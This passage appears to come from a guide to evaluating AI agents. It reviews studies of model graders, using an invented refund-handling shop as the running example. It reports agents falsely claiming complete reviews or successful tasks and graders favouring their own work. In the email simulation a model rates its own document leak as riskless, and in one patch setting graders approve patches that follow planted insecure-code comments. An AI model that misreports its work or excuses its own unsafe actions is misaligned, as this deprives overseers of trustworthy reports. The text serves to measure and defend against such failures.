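Both studies asked graders to choose between answers, but the shop would more often ask whether a single conversation met a list of criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this format with 12 models. It used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. It measured how often each grader marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for the grader's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work.

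Nearly all the ratios on written instructions were above 1, but only two were clearly above 1, and the larger of those was 1.30. The results on code varied widely.

| Grader | Ratio on code tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares two error rates and is not an error rate itself. If GPT-5 wrongly passed 1% of other models' failed tests (an invented figure), it would wrongly pass 20% of its own. It was still the most accurate grader on this benchmark, giving the right verdict on 97% of code tests.

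Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to judge. When they compared outputs of similar difficulty, its ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and to zero in the easiest. But they measured difficulty by how the 12 graders did on average. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it will probably misread it again when it grades, and an average across graders won't show that. Some of the apparent favoritism may therefore be the same error made twice. In either case, the grader passes broken code that running the test would have caught.

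A grader can favor its own work more easily when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The reference was a vote of five models, so this figure is less certain than the ones for code. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about following instructions. The shop should therefore trust the refund agent less when it judges whether it explained a refusal clearly than when it judges whether it mentioned the purchase date.

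In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work and found that they still preferred their own output to better work by people. This could be favoritism, or the models may have been unable to recognize what made the human work better.

### The same action in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, held the action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models by their own count, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, on four main datasets:

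- patches for SWE-bench issues, which the model rated for correctness
- patches in which the model had followed planted comments telling it to write insecure code
- 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails
- simulated company email accounts, in which an agent could leak confidential documents

Khullar and colleagues checked the correctness ratings against the results of SWE-bench's tests. They measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the grader rates a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A grader that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates the passing patch higher scores 1.

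| Prompt format | Where the patch appears | AUROC on the model's own patches |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | In a user's message, with nothing in the conversation to mark it as the model's work | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier reply, after which the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The grader put the wrong patch first in about 1% of pairs when it rated patches in a new conversation, and in about 11% when it rated each patch in the same reply that produced it. The error rate rose mainly because ratings of bad patches went up more than ratings of good ones. Raising the pass mark would have corrected a uniform rise.

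The 0.99 may overstate the model's skill at judging patches, because a model that has memorized SWE-bench's fixes can easily recognize a wrong one. The drop between formats is more reliable.

The effect also appeared in safety decisions. In one setting, a grader was five times more likely to approve a patch that followed the planted instructions. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

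Khullar and colleagues added a sentence to the new-conversation format saying that the grader, or another model, had written the patch. Average ratings typically changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The structure of the conversation therefore matters more than stated authorship, and the shop risks little by telling a grader in a new conversation who did the work. The experiment doesn't show whether saying "another agent did this" would undo the bias in the old conversation.

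Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. Changing how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code had no consistent effect. Evidence on self-preference is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased.

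Pasting the trajectory into a new conversation largely avoids self-attribution, and it is simpler than most remedies in this area. Grading in the old conversation is cheaper, though, because the model provider can reuse its stored computation on the earlier messages. Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges, so their figures may not carry over to an agent that has worked for hours.

### Why a self-grader looks better on other people's work

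The more serious finding for anyone validating a grader is that the two formats that had done badly each scored 0.99 when Khullar and colleagues replaced the grader's own patches with another model's. Developers usually test graders in a similar way, on a fixed set of examples often written by people or by another model.

A developer who ran only that test would conclude that asking a follow-up question does no harm. The developer would then set a pass mark using those examples and apply the grader to the agent's own patches, where its AUROC is 0.89 or 0.92. The bias can also appear when a model grades work it didn't produce. Ratings still shifted in the prepared computer-use situations, which none of the graders had produced. On code, though, the bias was concentrated in cases where a model rated its own work.

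The shop's calibration set could easily have this fault. Suppose the staff label 100 conversations from last year's refund agent, which ran on a different model, and the new agent catches 27 of the 30 failures when it grades those conversations as if they were its own. It might catch only 20 of 30 failures in its own conversations (all figures are invented). It would then miss ten failures where the shop expected it to miss three, and the shop could not have predicted this from the calibration results.

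To get an accurate figure, the shop should have the current agent produce the runs, have people label them, and have the agent grade them in exactly the format it will use later. The shop should repeat this when it changes the model, because the new model's work will be different.

Research on self-review has the same weakness. Tsui's main experiment used planted errors, so its finding that reasoning models have a small blind spot may not hold for errors they make themselves. Song's comparison of old and fresh sessions also used planted errors. The reviewing model had not made those errors itself, which may be why the old conversation did so little harm.

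### When an agent reports success

Agents grade their own work even when nobody asks them to. An agent that writes "Your refund is on its way" is claiming that it completed the task, and in many deployments that claim is the only assessment of the run that anyone reads.

In a small test by one developer, two inexpensive models each attempted four browser tasks 20 times, and a program checked the final page against a condition set beforehand. The agents never reported failure in any of the 160 runs, and in 91 of them they reported success on a task they had not done. The rate of false reports depended heavily on the task, because both models always logged in to a website but almost always failed to operate a set of changing controls. One of the models did report a more obvious failure, in 18 of 20 further runs where the developer deliberately broke off the session halfway through a login.

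Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues ran a much larger test with stronger models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave 12 models collections of files to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. The tools worked, each collection fitted within the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program then checked which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count as opened.

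The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs: the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, but never left a gap unmentioned without making such a claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 54.

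Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Shared error can't explain the false claims, because each agent had a record in its context of which files it had opened.

Reports from ordinary work have the same problem at a lower rate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent changed the code and announced that it had repaired a database's setup, without establishing that the change worked. The user restarted the server and got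 the same errors. The agent's new routine threw away every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment.

A single unsupported claim in a long report may be trivial. Researchers who looked only for severe cases, such as false reports about code already in production, found them in 1.8% of sessions from the same dataset. The 37% figure is useful for deciding whether to read an agent's reports sceptically, while the 1.8% is a better starting point for estimating serious damage.

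How often a failing agent claims success also depends on the benchmark and the model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents designed to announce when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Easier tasks had higher rates, because agents declared them finished after very little exploration. A confident closing message can also mislead a separate grader that reads it.

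If an agent reports success after almost every run, good or bad, the shop can't use those reports to tell which runs were good. A report of failure is more useful because it is rare, and the shop should always send that conversation to an employee.

### When self-review is worth having

Self-review is most useful where the agent can check its answer against explicit conditions. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, the gains from self-review were larger on types of question that other models had rated as easy to verify (rank correlation 0.65). Before paying a refund, for example, the agent can compare the amount with $100 and the purchase date with today's date, which takes little extra work. The rule table should still block bad payments, but the agent will attempt fewer of them.

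For open-ended work, a self-review is more useful as a list of objections than as an approval. Song's single reviews raised an average of 5.6 objections per piece of work in the old session and 4.5 in a fresh one. In both cases, an average of 1.4 objections matched one of the five planted errors. Some of the others may have been real, unplanted faults, but many were noise, and every kind of review missed most of the planted errors. A person can check an objection and dismiss it, but an approval doesn't show them where to look for faults the review missed.

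Asking for a second review in the same session lowered precision from 26.2% to 21.0%, with only 1.1 of 5.5 objections matching. If the shop wants another review, it should pay for a new session.

The best reason to keep self-review is that the agent can run checks during it. A test result, a database query or a server restart can give the model information it did not have when it did the work, which rereading cannot do. The coding agent in the database case would have found its mistake if it had restarted the server, as the user did. The refund agent could query the payment ledger before telling a customer that the money is on its way.

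The shop should verify that the query happened, since the agents in the file reviews claimed to have read files they never opened. A program can check that the trajectory contains a ledger query between the payment and the closing message. If the agent also writes the test, the test may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. This becomes a larger problem when an agent keeps changing itself.

Even a real query catches only some kinds of error. It would stop the refund agent from announcing a payment that never went through, but it wouldn't catch the $95 refund to Dana Reyes. The ledger would show $95, as the agent intended, so an agent that had misread her request wouldn't notice the mistake.

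## Using a separate model as the grader

A separate model is more likely than the refund agent to catch that the agent misread Dana Reyes's request, but it can also invent requirements or accept a false account of what the agent did. How often it makes these errors depends a lot on what the developer gives it to read.

### Writing the rubric

The shop should write its rubric from the refund policy and the customer's request before anyone looks at a run. Rosset and colleagues learned this while building the Universal Verifier, their grader for web agents. In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it wrote lenient criteria that it could see the agent had met. The researchers then had the model write the rubric from the task alone and score the run in a later step.

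A model that writes a rubric also tends to add requirements that nobody asked for, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it got 5 of 6 and passed.

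Criteria should also be independent, so that one mistake isn't penalized several times. In another task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then correctly reported Timberlake's net worth. The verifier took points off for the choice but not for the lookup. Criteria that apply only in certain circumstances, such as explaining a refusal, should count toward the score only when those circumstances arise.

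The grader needs evidence from the environment, such as the refund row and the identity log, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. A grader given the full trajectory may still not compare the message with that evidence. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one agent claimed at the end of its reply that it had cancelled a subscription, but no cancellation appeared in the tool results. A grader went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. Checking the closing message against the evidence should therefore be a separate grading criterion.

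Anthropic recommends a separate grader call for each dimension of quality and an "Unknown" option so that the grader doesn't have to guess when evidence is missing. The shop should count the "Unknown" answers and send them to an employee, since a grader could otherwise look accurate by skipping every hard case.

Here is an invented rubric for the refund agent's tone and explanation.

| Criterion | Pass if | What the grader reads |
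|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent told the customer how much it would refund, or that it would refund nothing | Agent's messages |
| Reason (only if the agent paid less than the customer asked for) | The agent named the policy rule that limited the refund | Messages and written policy |
| Accuracy | Everything the agent said about the payment matches the records | Messages, refund row and tool results |
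| Tone | No message belittles the customer or the complaint | Whole conversation |

An agent that told Dana it had refunded her whole $95 order could pass all four lines of the rubric. This is intended, because the rubric grades how the agent explained its decision, and the end-state check already fails the run for the wrong refund amount.

Employees should then label a sample of conversations on each line, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and read every case where they and the grader disagree. The grader or the employee may be wrong, or the criterion may be badly worded. Rosset and colleagues made some of their largest gains this way. Their expert noticed that the verifier was failing runs for trivial reasons and wrote a general rule separating nitpicks from critical failures. An automated research agent that started from blank prompts mostly fixed individual cases. It reached about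 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, and it improved on the expert's prompts when it started from them.

Small gains after editing a rubric may be due to chance. The Universal Verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts. The shop should repeat the grading before concluding that an edit helped, and keep some labelled conversations out of the tuning.

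### How the Universal Verifier works

Web agents leave their evidence mostly in screenshots, and a long run has too many for a model to study closely at once. The Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, divides the work as follows:

1. It writes a rubric from the task and checks whether any criteria depend on each other.
2. It scores the rubric using only the written record of the agent's actions.
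3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
4. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and decides which conditional criteria apply.
5. It scores the rubric again, with screenshots overruling anything the agent claimed.
6. It looks for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
7. It decides separately whether the user got what they wanted, and records where the run went wrong.

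Scoring twice helps expose invented claims. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%. Scoring this thoroughly takes many model calls, though. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65.

The verifier reports two results because an agent can work well and still fail. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, counting only the criteria that applied:

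process score = points earned / maximum points

The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right and reports the problem, the agent can get a process score of 1 and still fail on outcome. The same could happen to the refund agent if the payment system were down. The shop would want to know that the customer received no money, but rewriting the agent's instructions because of the outage would be a mistake.

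### Results, and what a stronger model changed

Rosset and colleagues compared their system, the Universal Verifier, with two older graders, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of human-labelled runs. They also ran the older graders on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. The table shows outcome verdicts, with false passes given as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful runs.

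| Grader and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
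| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

On the 140 runs, the stronger model mainly made the older graders stricter. WebVoyager accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected nearly twice as many successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa fell. A team that looked only at false passes would have considered both upgrades very successful.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not from the model. That holds for overall agreement, since the verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 on the 140 runs even when it used only GPT-4o. But with GPT-4o it also passed 36% of the failed runs, so its near-zero rate of false passes needs both the design and a strong model.

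The Universal Verifier also rejects almost a third of successful runs. These false fails are tolerable if each one only takes up five minutes of an employee's time, but they are a bigger problem for anyone measuring success rates. On the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-5's success rate was 90.6% according to the benchmark's own grader and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate may well be between the two.

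### When the grader changes the labels

The two kappas of 0.64 and 0.58 look similar to the agreement between people, which was 0.53 to 0.57 on the second set, but neither is a clean test. Rosset and colleagues used the 140 runs while developing the verifier, so its prompts had been tuned to those labels. For the 106 runs, two outside annotators judged each run before and after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons, and the 0.58 uses the labels they gave afterward.

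| Human labels for the 106 runs | Kappa with verifier | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's output | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |
| After seeing it | 0.63 | 4% | 35% |

(The 0.63 differs from the 0.58 because the 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier.) Before seeing the verifier's output, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on the annotators seeing its output first.

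Based on the published rates, people passed about 29 of the 106 runs at first and about 17 afterwards, while the verifier passed 15. Individual annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

Many of the changes were probably corrections. One annotator had approved a run in which the agent set all the right filters for a used Porsche, then saw from the verifier's reasons that the results showed a cheaper car. In another run, the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. People skim long runs and give credit for a method that looks sensible. In a separate check, an expert reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled successful and judged eight of them failures under Microsoft's guidelines.

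But people also defer to confident, detailed explanations, and this study can't show how much of the change came from deference. Measuring that would require a comparison group that looked at the run again without an explanation, or one that read plausible but wrong reasons.

Employees should record their verdicts on the shop's calibration set before seeing the grader's. Where they disagree with the grader, its reasons can help them find evidence, and an employee who changes a verdict should name the ledger entry or message that justifies the change. The shop should keep both the original and revised labels. If it reports only the revised ones, part of the grader's measured accuracy will come from its influence on the employees.

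### How accurately models check single criteria

A good rubric still needs a grader that can tell whether the agent met each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on its own with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items has one piece of agent work, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the work meets it. The work is either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), or a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled every item separately, their agreement had a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

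Agents had met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, which would give that grader a score of 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
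| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human groups, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models came close to the human groups. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B did nearly as well as the best models on reports but much worse on trajectories, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of tool calls. The refund agent's conversations are shorter than either, so these figures are only a rough guide for the shop. They also somewhat overstate how well graders perform, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

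Graders most often erred by accepting partial evidence or by adding requirements not in the criterion. Some replaced the written standard with their own. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English, even though the criterion required the agent to reply in Chinese. A grader given the shop's written policy therefore may not apply it.

Telling the grader to be strict does not reliably help. On coding trajectories, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt tuned for one grader has to be measured again when the grader model changes.

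Checking several criteria in one call saves money, but it greatly reduced accuracy on long trajectories. With four or five criteria per call, all six tested models became less accurate on coding work. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria and 35.4 with five. On research reports, no model lost more than 6.5 points, and some improved. The figures are noisy because this experiment used a fifth of the benchmark, with probably only about 30 unmet coding criteria.

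Length may explain the difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded essays, chat replies and other mostly short texts both ways and reached the same main conclusions. Grading one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For four lines about a short customer chat, separate calls are probably affordable, and the shop can use its own labels to test whether they are necessary.

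### Asking the same grader several times

A model can give different verdicts on the same run, so developers often ask three or more times and take the majority. If the grader gives the right verdict with probability *p* each time, and its verdicts vary independently, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When *p* is 0.7, this gives 0.78. When *p* is 0.3, it gives 0.22, so voting makes a mistaken grader more consistently mistaken.

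Peng and colleagues found that majority voting can raise or lower a grader's accuracy. Three votes raised accuracy on coding work by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most of the benefit came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, the model was usually wrong, with a single vote right 10.5% of the time and a majority of seven right only 2.4% of the time.

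In *trajectory-judge*, a 14-billion-parameter model graded each run three times and missed 42 runs in which the agent made an unsupported claim. In 32 of those runs, all three attempts missed the claim, so no voting rule could have caught it. A team can easily check its own grader for this problem by grading its labelled failures three times and counting how many misses are unanimous.

### Does another model family help?

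Using another company's model as the grader prevents it from recognizing and favoring its own work, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

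Shared errors distort scores in a predictable direction. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this method overrated models weaker than the grader because it accepted wrong answers that matched the grader's own. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions the grader had got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of graders contains. If *k* graders make errors with an average correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth

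k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average φ of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence followed from another, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. The correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset.

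Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 people as an error, and people often disagree about these sentences. That disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli tested short classification and preference questions, not agent runs.

RuVerBench is closer to agent work and gives a more hopeful result. Errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that good graders are not interchangeable, but the errors were still not independent. If overlap means the share of two graders' combined errors that both made, two graders that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5% by chance. A grader from a second model family would therefore disagree with many of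 the first grader's mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

Even a different kind of model may make many of the same errors as other graders. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two classifier-like models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no reasoning. On rating scales, graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated 96.0% of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, the graders would have repeated about half. Some of these may not be real errors, since human raters had often disagreed on the same items. Even so, a jury of these models never clearly beat the best single one.

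Brand names are a poor guide to how similarly two models grade. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models to find the step where an agent went wrong. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step as GPT-5.5 in 24 of 57 runs, but matched GPT-6.1 Sol in only 14. Agreement depended more on whether the graders tended to blame early or late steps than on their brand.

The shop should measure how often two graders pass the same runs among its own failed runs. Suppose each grader passes 9 of 30 runs labelled as failures. If their errors were independent, both would pass about three of the same runs. If both pass eight of the same runs, the second grader catches only one failure that the first missed, so it adds almost nothing, even if a different company made it.

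Giving a grader better evidence can help more than adding a second grader. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models from different families judge factual claims made false by changing a number or a name. Without a reference text, all three accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict for changed numbers, and 18 times as often for changed names. With a trusted reference, they never all accepted the same false claim. This is a best case, because the references were known to be correct and relevant. For the refund agent, the payment ledger comes close to that standard, so the shop should give one grader the ledger before it pays for a second.

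### Outputs that win approval

Persuasive writing can raise an agent's grade without making its output any better. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a survey of model grading, describes an experiment in which a GPT-4 grader gave high rankings to a response with no useful content because of how it was written. Graders also tend to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own style. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rate is weak evidence of how often current graders make mistakes.

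The more recent *trajectory-judge* added an unsupported claim to the final reply of otherwise unchanged runs. A grader that saw only the outcome flagged the altered runs only 16 percentage points more often than the originals, and one that saw every step flagged them only 18 points more often. Both graders were 14-billion-parameter models, so a frontier model might do better, but the test shows that a false claim can have little effect on an agent's grade even when the grader has the evidence to refute it.

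This can happen without the agent intending it, because a shop that keeps whichever instructions score best may end up with ones that produce reassuring messages. To measure the risk, the shop can take labelled failures, rewrite only the closing message so that it confidently reports success, and count how many verdicts change from fail to pass. For criteria that can be checked against the records, the shop can withhold the closing message from the grader. It can't do that for tone, because the grader has to judge the message itself, so employees should keep reading a random sample of the conversations that pass.

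## Fixed checks and model graders compared on the same runs

Most of the error rates so far come from studies of a single kind of check. Developers can learn little from comparing a fixed check in one study with a model grader in another, because the tasks, agents and labels all differ. A few studies, however, used both kinds to judge the same work and treated a third party's verdicts as correct.

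### The same 1,106 web runs

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs in which agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning and labelled each run a success or a failure. The researchers then compared 12 model graders and each benchmark's official scoring program with the experts' labels on 1,106 of the runs, and kept the rest for development. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results describe the graders of that time.

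The official programs had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. No model grader reached 70% precision. The most precise was GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Those rates correspond to these counts:

| | Official programs | GPT-4o grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 165 | 245 |
| False passes | 32 | 106 |
| False fails | 130 | 50 |
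| All errors | 162 | 156 |

The programs and the grader made almost the same number of mistakes, but the programs mostly rejected successful runs, while the grader mostly accepted failed ones. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts accepted 55.1% of Claude's runs, compared with 30.8% for the official program and 64.1% for the GPT-4o grader.

Both checks also ranked two agents in the wrong order on WebArena. The experts accepted 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The program accepted 25.6% of GPT-4o's runs and 29.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The grader accepted 50.0% and 52.6%, ranking GPT-4o lower even though the grader itself ran on GPT-4o.

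### Why the benchmarks differ so much

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The number of successful runs in this table follows from the published rates.

| Benchmark | Successful runs | Program: precision / recall | GPT-4o grader: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 37 | 100% / 91.9% | 94.6% / 94.6% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 | 85.2% / 58.2% | 63.0% / 86.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 | 83.3% / 38.5% | 63.0% / 55.8% |
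| WebArena | 119 | 79.0% / 53.8% | 70.2% / 89.1% |
| AssistantBench | 8 | 25.0% / 12.5% | 77.8% / 87.5% |

WorkArena consists of 18 basic tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Each task has a definite result, such as a completed form, so a program can check for it. The refund row in the shop's database is a similar case.

Many WebArena tasks end with a written reply, which the program may compare with a stored text. One task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the program failed the run because it accepted only the park's name.

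AssistantBench gives agents questions to answer on the open web, and its program scores each reply by how many words it shares with a stored answer. The program can therefore give a low score to a correct reply that is worded differently, and a high score to a wrong reply that shares most of its words with the stored answer. The 25% figure is very rough because the program passed only four runs, one of them correctly. Agents succeeded in only eight runs overall.

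WorkArena++ uses the same software as WorkArena, but its tasks combine several steps. The program's recall on WorkArena++ is less than half its recall on WorkArena. A likely reason is that longer tasks give the program more conditions to test. The grader's recall is also much lower on WorkArena++, so longer tasks seem to be harder for both kinds of check.

The grader often passed failed runs because it accepted the agent's account. One agent that had to buy a box of cereal only put it in the cart, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent repeatedly tried and failed to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the run. A program that checked for an order in the first run and for the filter in the second would have failed both.

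### A stricter grader on the same data

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran their grader, WebJudge, on the AgentRewardBench runs. WebJudge lists the key requirements of a task, keeps the screenshots relevant to them, and ignores the agent's final reply. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the official programs.

WebJudge achieved this result largely by rejecting more runs, so it is weak evidence that model grading has caught up. On WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++ together, the published rates imply that WebJudge's recall was about 48%, compared with 52% for the programs. On WorkArena++, it passed about 10 runs, while the experts accepted 52. Xue and colleagues also measured how far each check's success rates were from the experts'. The average gap was 10.5 percentage points for WebJudge with o4-mini and 9.8 for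 the programs. With GPT-4o, WebJudge was less precise (73.7%), but its average gap was only 5.9 points.

A developer can therefore get a model grader that errs in roughly the same way as a fixed check, including the false fails. The o4-mini version is safer for picking out successful runs to learn from, while the GPT-4o version gives a better estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

### Letting the grader inspect the application

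All these model graders read a recording of the run. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, also gave graders access to the phone or computer after the agent had finished. They compared three methods:

- A model judge reads the request and the final screenshot and answers in one word.
- A generated program is a script that a model writes for the task, with full access to the machine, and that runs once.
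- VeriCUA inspects the application to find its folders and databases, writes a rubric for the request, and then chooses what to read for each requirement.

VeriCUA does not accept the agent's statements alone as proof. It needs only one stored record, such as a file or a database entry, to confirm a requirement, but two separate findings to reject it. If there isn't enough evidence to do either, VeriCUA abstains.

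The comparison covered AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). Gemini 3 Flash powered the agents and all three methods, so in each method the model graded its own runs in a new conversation. The benchmarks' official programs supplied the reference verdicts. In the table, an abstention on a successful run counts as a false fail.

| Benchmark | Method | False passes, share of failed runs | False fails, share of successful runs | Abstentions |
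|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Model judge | 15.4% | 30.3% | 0% |
| | Generated program | 16.9% | 15.2% | 0% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% | 18% |
| OSWorld | Model judge | 27.9% | 25.0% | 0% |
| | Generated program | 25.9% | 21.9% | 0% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | Model judge | 24.8% | 40.0% | 0% |
| | Generated program | 21.7% | 27.5% | 0% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 40.0% | 30% |

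VeriCUA had the fewest false passes on every benchmark, but the generated program correctly passed more of the successful runs on OSWorld and ScienceBoard. When VeriCUA returned a verdict, it matched the official program's 88.7% to 95.1% of the time. The AndroidWorld false-pass rates are based on only about 40 failed runs, of which VeriCUA wrongly passed three.

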